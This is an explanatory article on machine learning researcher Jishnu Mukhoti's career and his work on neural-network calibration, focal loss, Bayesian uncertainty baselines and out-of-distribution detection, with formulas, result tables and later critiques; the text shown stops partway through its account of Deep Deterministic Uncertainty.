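# Jishnu Mukhoti: career and research on reliable deep learning

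## Education, research posts and current work

Jishnu Mukhoti is a machine learning researcher who builds AI systems for finance at Finster AI, a London company whose founding team he joined in January 2024. He earned his doctorate at the University of Oxford, and most of his published research dates from his years there. Much of it concerns how far people should trust a neural network's answers. His papers deal with networks that are more confident than they are accurate, inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the abilities a large model loses when it is fine-tuned for a new task.

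### How a classifier arrives at a confidence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, say cat, dog and truck. In a neural network, the image passes through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights. The layer before the last produces a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, which researchers call the features of the image. The last layer turns these features into one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

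$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.67.

Training means running labelled examples through the network and gradually adjusting the weights so that the correct class receives more probability. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

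This procedure does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.67 on new images will be right two times in three. Softmax also has no option for "none of these". Given a picture of a teapot, it still divides all the probability among cat, dog and truck, and may assign most of it to one of them. The teapot is an out-of-distribution (OoD) input, meaning a kind of input that the training data did not contain.

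### From Jadavpur to Oxford

According to his CV, Mukhoti studied computer science and engineering at Jadavpur University in Kolkata from 2012 to 2016. He wrote papers with colleagues in India on recognizing handwritten Bangla and Hindi digits and on finding patterns in economic time series. From June 2016 to August 2017 he was a software engineer at Amazon in Hyderabad, where he worked on a service that copied data in real time from Amazon's working databases to those used for analysis.

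He moved to Oxford in October 2017 for a master's degree in computer science under Yarin Gal. Gal's group, Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML), is known for Bayesian deep learning, which aims to get usable uncertainty estimates from neural networks. Mukhoti wrote his master's thesis on benchmarks for such methods in image segmentation. Two papers followed in November 2018, both on how to tell whether one uncertainty method is better than another.

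### Re-running a baseline

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, while a Bayesian treatment produces a probability distribution over sets of weights, called the posterior. This is useful because many different sets of weights can fit the training data about equally well and still disagree about a new input, and the amount of disagreement is informative. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of any substantial size, so researchers propose approximations and compare them.

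One of the least computationally demanding is Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), which Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but MC dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the measure of uncertainty. Because MC dropout is easy to add to an existing network, it became a standard baseline for judging new methods.

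Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that several newer methods had beaten a version of Monte Carlo dropout that had not been fully trained. Researchers usually compared these methods on small regression problems from the public UCI dataset repository, in which a model predicts a number, such as the strength of a batch of concrete. In the early papers, researchers including Gal and Ghahramani trained every network for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) because they also wanted to compare running times. Later researchers trained their new methods until the results stopped improving, then compared them with the old 40-epoch results. In some cases, a new method had beaten only a rival that had itself been compared with the 40-epoch results.

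As a remedy, Mukhoti and colleagues trained MC dropout for 4,000 epochs on nine of the datasets, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the protein data). In another run, they also searched over the dropout rate and a noise parameter, choosing the pair that performed best on a held-out fifth of the training data. They took the figures for competing methods from those methods' original papers. The table gives the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake, for dropout and two of the competing methods, VMG and PBP-MV. Lower values are better.

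| Dataset | Dropout, 40 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs with search | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.70 | 3.11 |
| Concrete strength | 5.23 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.08 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Naval propulsion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
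| Power plant | 4.02 | 4.00 | 4.01 | 4.04 | 3.91 |
| Protein structure | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
| Red wine quality | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

VMG has lower error than the 40-epoch baseline on seven of the nine datasets. Compared with the baseline trained for 4,000 epochs with a parameter search, VMG does better on two datasets, ties on three and does worse on four. Training the old baseline for longer and tuning it more carefully greatly changed how this published method compared with it.

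The tuning matters more than the paper's framing suggests. On the energy data, longer training cut the error from 1.66 to 1.08, and the parameter search then cut it to 0.54, so about half of the improvement came from the search. A fair benchmark therefore has to put equal effort into tuning each method, which is harder to check than the number of epochs.

The paper also claims somewhat more than its tables support. According to its introduction, dropout outperforms every rival except PBP-MV, to which it comes a close second. But on log-likelihood, which tests both accuracy and uncertainty by rewarding a model for giving high probability to the true value, VMG beats dropout on the energy and protein data, HS-BNN beats it on naval propulsion (5.52 against 4.45), and one version of SGHMC, a sampling method, beats it on the yacht data. Some of dropout's wins are also smaller than the standard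 errors, such as 4.82 ± 0.16 against VMG's 4.89 ± 0.12 on concrete. Gal had also co-invented the method that the paper defends. The original comparisons are still unsound, however, and the results support the abstract's narrower claim that a properly trained baseline beats or keeps up with methods introduced as better.

Gal later contributed to *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021), which published shared benchmarks for uncertainty and robustness. Most of its many contributors were at Google.

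### Scoring an uncertainty map

The other paper of 2018 took the problem to street scenes. In semantic segmentation a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image: road, pedestrian, bus. A Bayesian version also produces an uncertainty for every pixel, which gives a second image, the uncertainty map. A labelled dataset records the true class of each pixel, but no dataset records how uncertain a model ought to have been. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, therefore judged the map by the mistakes. A model that is confident should be right, and a model that is wrong should have been uncertain. (They did not require the converse, since a model can be unsure about a rare class and still get it right.)

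Their procedure divides the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A patch counts as accurate if more than half its pixels have the right label, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds the average over the validation set. That sorts the patches into four groups. Writing $n_{ac}$ for the number that are accurate and certain, $n_{au}$ for accurate and uncertain, $n_{ic}$ for inaccurate and certain, and $n_{iu}$ for inaccurate and uncertain, the three metrics are

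$$p(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain}) = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_{ac}+n_{ic}}, \qquad p(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{inaccurate}) = \frac{n_{iu}}{n_{ic}+n_{iu}},$$

$$\text{PAvPU} = \frac{n_{ac}+n_{iu}}{n_{ac}+n_{au}+n_{ic}+n_{iu}}.$$

PAvPU stands for "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty" and is simply the share of patches that fall into one of the two desirable groups.

The uncertainty itself can come from either of two formulas. Predictive entropy averages the softmax probabilities over all the passes through the network and measures how evenly the average is spread, using the entropy $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

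$$I = H\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H[p_t]$$

Here $T$ is the number of passes and $p_t$ the softmax probabilities on pass $t$. Suppose a pixel could be road or pavement, and there are two passes. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), so the predictive entropy is 0.69. Each pass has zero entropy, so the mutual information is also 0.69. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy is still 0.69, but the mutual information is zero.

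Disagreement between passes suggests epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data and shrinks with more of it. If the passes agree that several classes are about equally likely, that suggests aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input and doesn't shrink with more training data. The maps from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street photographs, are consistent with this. Predictive entropy was high along the edges of cars and pedestrians, where noise is likely. Mutual information was high inside objects that the network confused, such as the bonnet of the camera car at the bottom of every picture.

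For the test, Mukhoti and Gal added only four dropout layers to the middle of DeepLab-v3+, then among the best segmentation networks, because dropout after every layer made training too slow. They compared MC dropout at a fixed rate of 0.5 with concrete dropout, a variant that learns its dropout rates during training. An unmodified network was the control. It gives the same output on every pass, so its mutual information is always zero and only its entropy is usable.

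| Model and uncertainty measure | p(accurate given certain) | p(uncertain given inaccurate) | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network, entropy | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| MC dropout, predictive entropy | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.786 |
| Concrete dropout, predictive entropy | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 0.963 | 0.672 | 0.827 |
| Concrete dropout, mutual information | 0.967 | 0.707 | 0.853 |

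The useful figures are in the middle column. The unmodified network flagged about 71% of its inaccurate patches as uncertain, while concrete dropout with predictive entropy flagged 91%. Accuracy fell only slightly. Mean intersection-over-union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, was 79.12 for concrete dropout and 78.05 for MC dropout, compared with a published 79.14 for DeepLab-v3+.

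PAvPU is a much weaker measure. MC dropout labelled 95.3% of pixels correctly, and a patch is inaccurate only if at least half its pixels are wrong, so at most about 9% of patches can be inaccurate. A model that marked no patch as uncertain would therefore score above 0.90, better than anything in the table, while flagging none of its mistakes. Mukhoti and Gal note that PAvPU reduces to patch accuracy in this case, but they don't point out this weakness. In the last two rows, mutual information catches fewer errors than predictive entropy yet gets a higher PAvPU, because it raises fewer false alarms and most patches are accurate.

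They did not rely on expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because it was too similar across the three models to guide a choice between them. After a standard one-parameter correction, the models had ECEs of 0.0182, 0.0161 and 0.0165. All the test images came from Cityscapes, the same source as the training data, so the experiment measured whether uncertainty tracks mistakes on familiar kinds of street but did not test unfamiliar scenes.

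### FiveAI, the doctorate and Meta

By then Mukhoti had started a research internship in Oxford with FiveAI, a British self-driving company, which lasted from August 2018 to August 2019. Stuart Golodetz and Puneet Dokania hosted him. He worked on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and this work led to a 2020 paper on focal loss, an alternative training loss. He shared first authorship with Viveka Kulharia, and the other co-authors were Golodetz, Dokania, Philip Torr and Amartya Sanyal. Sanyal was another of Torr's doctoral students and, judging by its title, wrote his thesis on a related subject, *Identifying and Exploiting Structures for Reliable Deep Learning* (Sanyal, 2021).

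In October 2019 Mukhoti began a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in engineering science. Torr, Gal and Dokania supervised him, so he belonged to both OATML and the Torr Vision Group, which works on computer vision. Mukhoti gives his thesis title as "Methods to Safely Scale Modern Neural Networks" and says he finished the doctorate in July 2024.

OATML describes his interest as approximate Bayesian inference done in a "scalable, light-weight manner". The obvious drawback of the 2018 methods is the amount of computation they need. MC dropout requires many passes through the network for every input, which makes it poorly suited to a moving car. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, his main project with the OATML students Andreas Kirsch and Joost van Amersfoort, estimates uncertainty in a single pass.

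Midway through his doctorate, Mukhoti did two summer internships at Meta's AI research division, both hosted by Tsung-Yu Lin and Ser-Nam Lim. The first, done remotely in 2021, produced a benchmark for detecting OoD inputs, with Borchun Chen and Ashish Shah among the co-authors. In the second, in New York in 2022, he worked on segmentation from free-form text labels, again with Shah and also with Omid Poursaeed and Rui Wang. He wrote the other large paper from this period, on what foundation models forget during fine-tuning, with only his three supervisors.

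### Finster AI

Mukhoti joined Finster AI six months before his doctorate ended. He says he is AI Lead there and designs AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to speed up financial decisions. He was still at the company in September 2025.

Finster AI was founded in 2023 and has 29 employees, according to Built In London's *Finster AI*. Its founder and chief executive is Siddhant (Sid) Jayakumar, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind. In October 2025 the company announced $15 million in seed and Series A funding, partly to open a New York office, according to PYMNTS's *Finster Raises $15 Million for AI-Native Research Platform for Financial Institutions*. In March 2026 FactSet (2026), a financial data provider, announced an investment in Finster and an early release of a banking product the two companies had built together. UBS Investment Bank joined FactSet in a Series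 B round that August.

Finster AI (2026) says its product handles research and document work for investment banks and asset managers. The company claims that the product can prepare client-ready briefing decks, model companies ahead of transactions and monitor sectors for events that might move a market, with results that users can trace to their sources. These claims come from a funding announcement that includes no measurements to support them.

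Jayakumar was more specific about reliability in AI Street's *Five minutes with Finster CEO Sid Jayakumar*. He said that the system bases its answers on company documents from its own data pipeline rather than on what a language model learned in training, that users can check each answer against its source, and that "I don't know" is better than an invented answer. When two sources disagree about a figure, the system shows both and lets the user choose. Jayakumar's concern with reliability clearly resembles the question behind Mukhoti's research, but he did not attribute the design to Mukhoti or to any of his papers.

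The six talks listed in Mukhoti's CV, given between 2020 and 2023 to audiences that included the self-driving company Waymo and Polytechnique Montréal, cover calibration, uncertainty estimation, OoD detection and segmentation. None is about governance or AI risk in the wider sense, and he appears to have given no published interview on either. The 2018 segmentation paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, to support the engineering point that it is essential to know when a model is uncertain in uses such as driving and medicine.

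## Making a classifier's confidence match its accuracy

Image classifiers trained in the usual way tend to be right less often than their confidence implies. Mukhoti's work at FiveAI traced part of this problem to the training loss and proposed a different one.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with a given confidence, the share that are right equals that confidence. Writing $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence, the condition is

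$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because few predictions share precisely the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, often 15 of them, and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

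Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of these are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%.

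This network's accuracy is 72%, but accuracy and ECE can vary independently. If the network gave all 100 predictions a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would be zero and its accuracy unchanged, but its confidence would no longer help identify doubtful predictions. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a network that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.1 also has an ECE of zero. A low ECE is therefore useful only when accuracy is also good. The ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses, and overconfident and underconfident predictions within the same bin cancel out.

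### Why training produces overconfidence

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia, Sanyal and colleagues (2020) first examined how a network becomes miscalibrated during training. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Throughout training, they tracked the loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

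The average loss on test images rose after epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. The misclassified images caused the rise, since the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. The softmax probabilities became more sharply peaked for both groups, which means the network grew more confident in its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

The paper's explanation is based on the size of the weights. The earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give "cat" a probability of 0.67. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.87. If the image shows a cat, cross-entropy falls from 0.41 to 0.14. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the training loss just by scaling up its scores, without getting any better at telling cats from dogs. Cross-entropy would reach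 zero only with infinitely large scores. But if a test image with the original scores shows a dog, the same doubling raises its loss from 1.41 to 2.14.

The evidence for the peaked predictions is stronger than the evidence about weights. In the paper's published NeurIPS 2020 reviews, one referee noticed that the plotted weight norms fell from about epoch 5 under every loss, even though overfitting did not appear until about epoch 150. Another suspected that the fall came from weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights during training. If so, the pressure towards larger weights could still exist, but the plot does not show it directly.

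### Focal loss

Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable. If $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

$$L = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 3$, the loss for an image with $p = 0.9$ is a thousandth of its cross-entropy.

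Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues connected this loss to the entropy of the prediction. For $\gamma \ge 1$, the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ is at least $1 - \gamma p$. Multiplying both by $-\log p$ gives

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p \;\ge\; -\log p + \gamma p \log p \;\ge\; -\log p - \gamma H$$

The last step works because $-p \log p$ is one term of the entropy $H$ and the other terms cannot be negative. Focal loss is therefore an upper bound on cross-entropy minus an entropy bonus, so lowering it should favor less peaked predictions. The bound is loose and shows only the direction of this effect. With two classes, $\gamma = 3$ and $p = 0.9$, focal loss is about 0.0001 and the right-hand side is about −0.87.

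The gradient, which determines how far each image moves the weights, gives a more exact account. The focal-loss gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$g(p, \gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p (1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

For $\gamma = 3$, this factor is about 1.13 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.004 at $p = 0.9$. An image the network gets wrong therefore moves the weights slightly more than it would under cross-entropy, while one it already classifies with high confidence barely moves them. This removes most of the pressure to keep scaling up the scores.

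The factor falls to 1 at about $p = 0.25$ when $\gamma = 3$, and just below 0.2 when $\gamma = 5$. Mukhoti and his colleagues used these crossing points to set $\gamma$ separately for each training image, with 5 when $p$ is below 0.2 and 3 otherwise, and called this version FLSD-53, for sample-dependent focal loss. At $p = 0.1$ the factor is 1.35 with $\gamma = 5$ and 1.29 with $\gamma = 3$, so the rule gives a badly misclassified image a little more influence than a fixed $\gamma$ of 3 would. Just below the cut-off it gives an image less influence, because the factor is 0.99 instead of 1.13. One referee criticised the rule as hand-crafted, and another worried that it made focal loss more cumbersome for the sake of "perceived originality". A third thought a fixed $\gamma$ did about as well, and later repetitions of the experiments support that view.

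### What the experiments found

The experiments also had to account for temperature scaling, a fix that takes much less computation. It leaves the trained network unchanged and divides all its scores by one number, $T$, before the softmax. An engineer chooses $T$ using held-out images. With $T = 2$, scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.87 to 0.67. Accuracy stays the same because the predicted class never changes.

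Mukhoti and his co-authors tested focal loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and two text collections, 20 Newsgroups and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The image networks were ResNet-50, ResNet-110, Wide-ResNet-26-10 and DenseNet-121. They compared focal loss with cross-entropy, the Brier loss (the squared error of the probabilities), MMCE (which adds a penalty for miscalibration to cross-entropy) and label smoothing, which takes 5% of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all the classes.

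Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, later measured the networks that Mukhoti and his coauthors had released. The table gives some of their results, with ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling. Focal loss uses a fixed $\gamma$ of 3.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy, ECE | Label smoothing, ECE | Focal loss, ECE | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, focal loss |
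|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.26 → 1.41 | 3.07 → 1.35 | 1.58 → 1.11 | 95.02 | 94.52 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 3.25 → 1.07 | 4.33 → 0.99 | 1.98 → 1.06 | 96.12 | 95.64 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 18.14 → 6.02 | 8.15 → 5.27 | 4.99 → 3.39 | 76.00 | 77.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.76 → 5.63 | 11.44 → 4.41 | 9.22 → 5.36 | 76.44 | 76.30 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 16.28 → 4.79 | 5.27 → 4.78 | 2.20 → 3.62 | 78.26 | 79.70 |
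| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.98 → 6.67 | 15.73 → 7.02 | 1.93 → 1.77 | 49.98 | 51.06 |

Before temperature scaling, networks trained with focal loss are much better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy in every row, with almost no loss of accuracy. Temperature scaling then removes most of the difference. For ResNet-50, the difference shrinks from about 13 percentage points to under 3 on CIFAR-100 and nearly disappears on CIFAR-10. Someone who already has a cross-entropy network and some held-out data can therefore get most of the benefit without retraining. Focal loss matters more when there is no held-out data, or on harder datasets, where it keeps part of its advantage after temperature scaling.

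One focal-loss network in the table gets worse after temperature scaling, going from 2.20 to 3.62. Vasilev and D'yakonov chose $T$ to maximize the likelihood of the held-out labels, whereas Mukhoti and his co-authors recommended in 2020 choosing it to minimize ECE, and the two criteria can give different values of $T$. One referee observed that focal loss seemed to work less well on text than on images and wanted a discussion of why.

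The claims about unfamiliar inputs were the weakest part of the submitted paper. Its introduction described focal-loss models as "significantly more robust to out-of-distribution samples". The evidence was histograms showing that networks trained on CIFAR-10 tended to give higher-entropy predictions on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Two referees asked for AUROC, which measures how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and his coauthors supplied it in their rebuttal, along with results on how well the networks detected artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But the referee who had raised corruption wanted to know whether confidence stayed calibrated on such images, and said that this "main request was not fulfilled". All four referees still favored acceptance, and the NeurIPS meta-reviewer told the team to clarify the wording of the claims.

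Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) had presented an earlier version of the work at a workshop of ICML, another machine learning conference. They claimed excellent calibration with no loss of accuracy "in almost all cases". According to Kulharia's *On using Focal Loss for Neural Network Calibration* (2020), it was a spotlight paper, among the top 10% of accepted papers. Sanyal also devoted a chapter of his thesis to focal loss.

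### The trouble with an improper loss

A loss is proper if predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. Cross-entropy is proper, but focal loss isn't. Suppose 70% of the images that a network can't tell apart are cats and the rest are dogs. With $\gamma = 1$, predicting 0.7 for "cat" gives an expected focal loss of about 0.328, while predicting 0.62 gives about 0.307. A network that minimized focal loss perfectly would predict about 0.62 and be right 70% of the time, so it seems odd that focal loss could improve calibration.

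"Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss" (2020) addresses this objection by noting that training labels are one-hot, meaning that each label gives one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0. For a single image with such a label, focal loss and cross-entropy have the same minimum, at $p = 1$. This argument holds for a large network that can fit each of its training images separately, but not for a network that can't tell apart images with different labels, as in the cat and dog example.

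Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a perfect minimizer of focal loss still picks the most probable class, so in principle focal loss does not reduce accuracy. But the minimizer's top probability is too low whenever it lies strictly between 0.5 and 1, except when classes are exactly tied. When there are many classes and the top probability is low, it can be too high. They also derived a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the minimizer's output without changing the predicted class.

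They then explained the good results of 2020 as two errors cancelling. Large networks trained on limited data become overconfident, focal loss lowers confidence, and at some value of $\gamma$ the two effects balance. Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit this explanation well. The best $\gamma$ rose from 0 for a small ResNet-8 to 1 for ResNet-20 and 2 for ResNet-110, and to 3 when ResNet-110 had only a tenth of the training data. On SVHN, which has more images, focal loss did not beat cross-entropy, and cross-entropy did better on most of 30 further datasets. This is the most serious limit on the 2020 result, because it means focal loss corrects a particular amount of overfitting and can overcorrect where there is less.

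Komisarenko and Kull (2024) showed in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that training with focal loss is equivalent to raising the network's confidence with a fixed formula and then applying a proper loss to the result. Because the formula supplies extra confidence during training, the network's own output stays underconfident on the training data. For common values of $\gamma$, the formula resembles temperature scaling with $T$ between 0.4 and 0.5. Cross-entropy networks typically need a $T$ of 2 to 2.5 to correct their overconfidence on new images. The product of these temperatures is about 1, so the two effects roughly cancel and focal-loss networks need little further correction.

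They also retrained ResNet-50 with five random seeds per loss, which addresses a referee's complaint that the 2020 results lacked confidence intervals. After temperature scaling, ECE on CIFAR-100 was 3.01% for cross-entropy, 1.28% for focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ and 1.89% for FLSD-53. On Tiny ImageNet it was 5.57%, 2.21% and 2.06%. Cross-entropy did best on CIFAR-10, with 1.03% against 1.48% for focal loss and 1.30% for FLSD-53. Focal loss with $\gamma = 7$ lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.66%, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1%.

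Kimura and Naganuma (2024) offer a different explanation in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*. They argue that focal loss makes the loss surface less sharply curved and conjecture that this helps calibration. Both this explanation and the cancellation account could be true, but the cancellation account makes the more useful prediction, which is how the best $\gamma$ should change with the data and the network.

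### Newer comparisons and language models

The central result of 2020 has held up for the kind of network and dataset on which it was first obtained. In one comparison in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), ECE was 3.95% with cross-entropy and 2.84% with focal loss, while accuracy fell from 81.01% to 80.55%. Two later variants, dual focal loss and AdaFocal, reached 2.68% and 2.58%, but these differences are well within the reported spread of the measurements. MMCE, at 4.02%, was no better than cross-entropy. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) likewise reports almost no loss of accuracy for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with 95.08% for cross-entropy and 95.04% for FLSD-53.

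Focal loss does not improve calibration for every network. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) reported that its effect depended heavily on the architecture, and that on one version of CIFAR-100 it left calibration worse than no correction. That paper was promoting a rival method, but its finding agrees with what Charoenphakdee and colleagues had predicted. Unbalanced data is another risk, which a NeurIPS referee had already asked about. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* proves that when some classes are extremely rare, focal loss can lower their already tiny probabilities further.

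Attention to hard examples may not explain why focal loss improves calibration. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) notes that inverse focal loss, which gives more weight to easy examples, has also improved calibration in some settings. Focal loss is still a standard point of comparison. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) combines it and other training methods with five corrections applied after training, including temperature scaling. The second comparison is fairer, because a new loss is of limited use if temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, improves calibration just as much.

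Language models are also trained with cross-entropy, at first to predict the next piece of text, yet *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes their next-token probabilities as generally well calibrated after this stage. A likely reason is that they train on most of their text only a few times, so they have less chance to overfit than a network that goes through the same 50,000 photographs hundreds of times. If so, the 2020 paper identified a problem with cross-entropy under heavy repetition rather than with cross-entropy in general.

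Language models become overconfident mostly during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One cause is that the reward models that score candidate answers in this stage often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. It would be hard to correct both errors with a single temperature, because it moves every confidence in the same direction.

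Even so, much of the repair work resembles temperature scaling more than a new loss. *SupportCal* (2026) fits one temperature to a post-trained model, using the original model as a reference and no labelled answers. *BAS* (2026) applies isotonic regression, a flexible correction that keeps confidences in the same order, to answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. ECE fell from 60–90% to low single digits. The correction adds no factual knowledge to the models, and it depends on held-out questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

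## Telling ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones

Calibrated confidence indicates how likely a network is to be wrong, but not why. A digit classifier may have low confidence both for a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 and for a photograph of a shoe. Its uncertainty about the scrawl is aleatoric, because more training data would not settle it, while its uncertainty about the shoe is epistemic, because nothing in the training data resembles a shoe. From 2021, Mukhoti worked with Kirsch and van Amersfoort on telling these two kinds of uncertainty apart.

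### Two kinds of uncertainty

A deep ensemble can measure both kinds of uncertainty. It consists of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The formula from Mukhoti and Gal's 2018 segmentation paper also applies here, with networks in place of dropout passes. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information (epistemic) and the networks' average entropy, called expected entropy (aleatoric). The table applies the formula to two networks choosing between 4 and 9, with entropy in bits.

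| Network A (4, 9) | Network B (4, 9) | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Predictive entropy is 1 bit in every row, so a detector that relies on it cannot tell the scrawls from the shoes. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues made this argument in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, a 2021 ICML workshop paper. They noted that the usual benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, which hides the problem.

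The second row also shows why one network is not enough. Each network's prediction has zero entropy, so someone who had trained only network A would see a confident 4. More generally, suppose two inputs have the same predictive entropy but the ensemble disagrees more about one of them. That input must have lower expected entropy, so at least one network gives it lower entropy than the other input and ranks the two in the wrong order. The proof doesn't show how many networks do this.

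To show the problem, Kirsch and his co-authors built Dirty-MNIST from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, to blend the codes of two digits and decode the result. Half of Dirty-MNIST is these ambiguous digits, each with several plausible labels, and the other half is ordinary ones. When they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as the unfamiliar data, softmax entropy separated the two datasets with an AUROC of only 83% to 84% for three networks.

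### How Deep Deterministic Uncertainty works

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues proposed Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a method that measures both kinds of uncertainty with one pass through a single network. The paper first circulated in 2021 as *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, and the computer vision conference CVPR published a version in 2023 as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*.

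DDU checks whether an image's features lie near those of the training images. This fails if the network gives a shoe almost the same features as a 4, a problem known as feature collapse. Ordinary training does little to prevent it, because it rewards only features that help separate the classes. DDU therefore tries to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs:

$$K_L\,\|x_1-x_2\| \;\le\; \|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \;\le\; K_U\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

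A function $f$ that satisfies this for some positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$ is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in an image from causing large jumps in its features.

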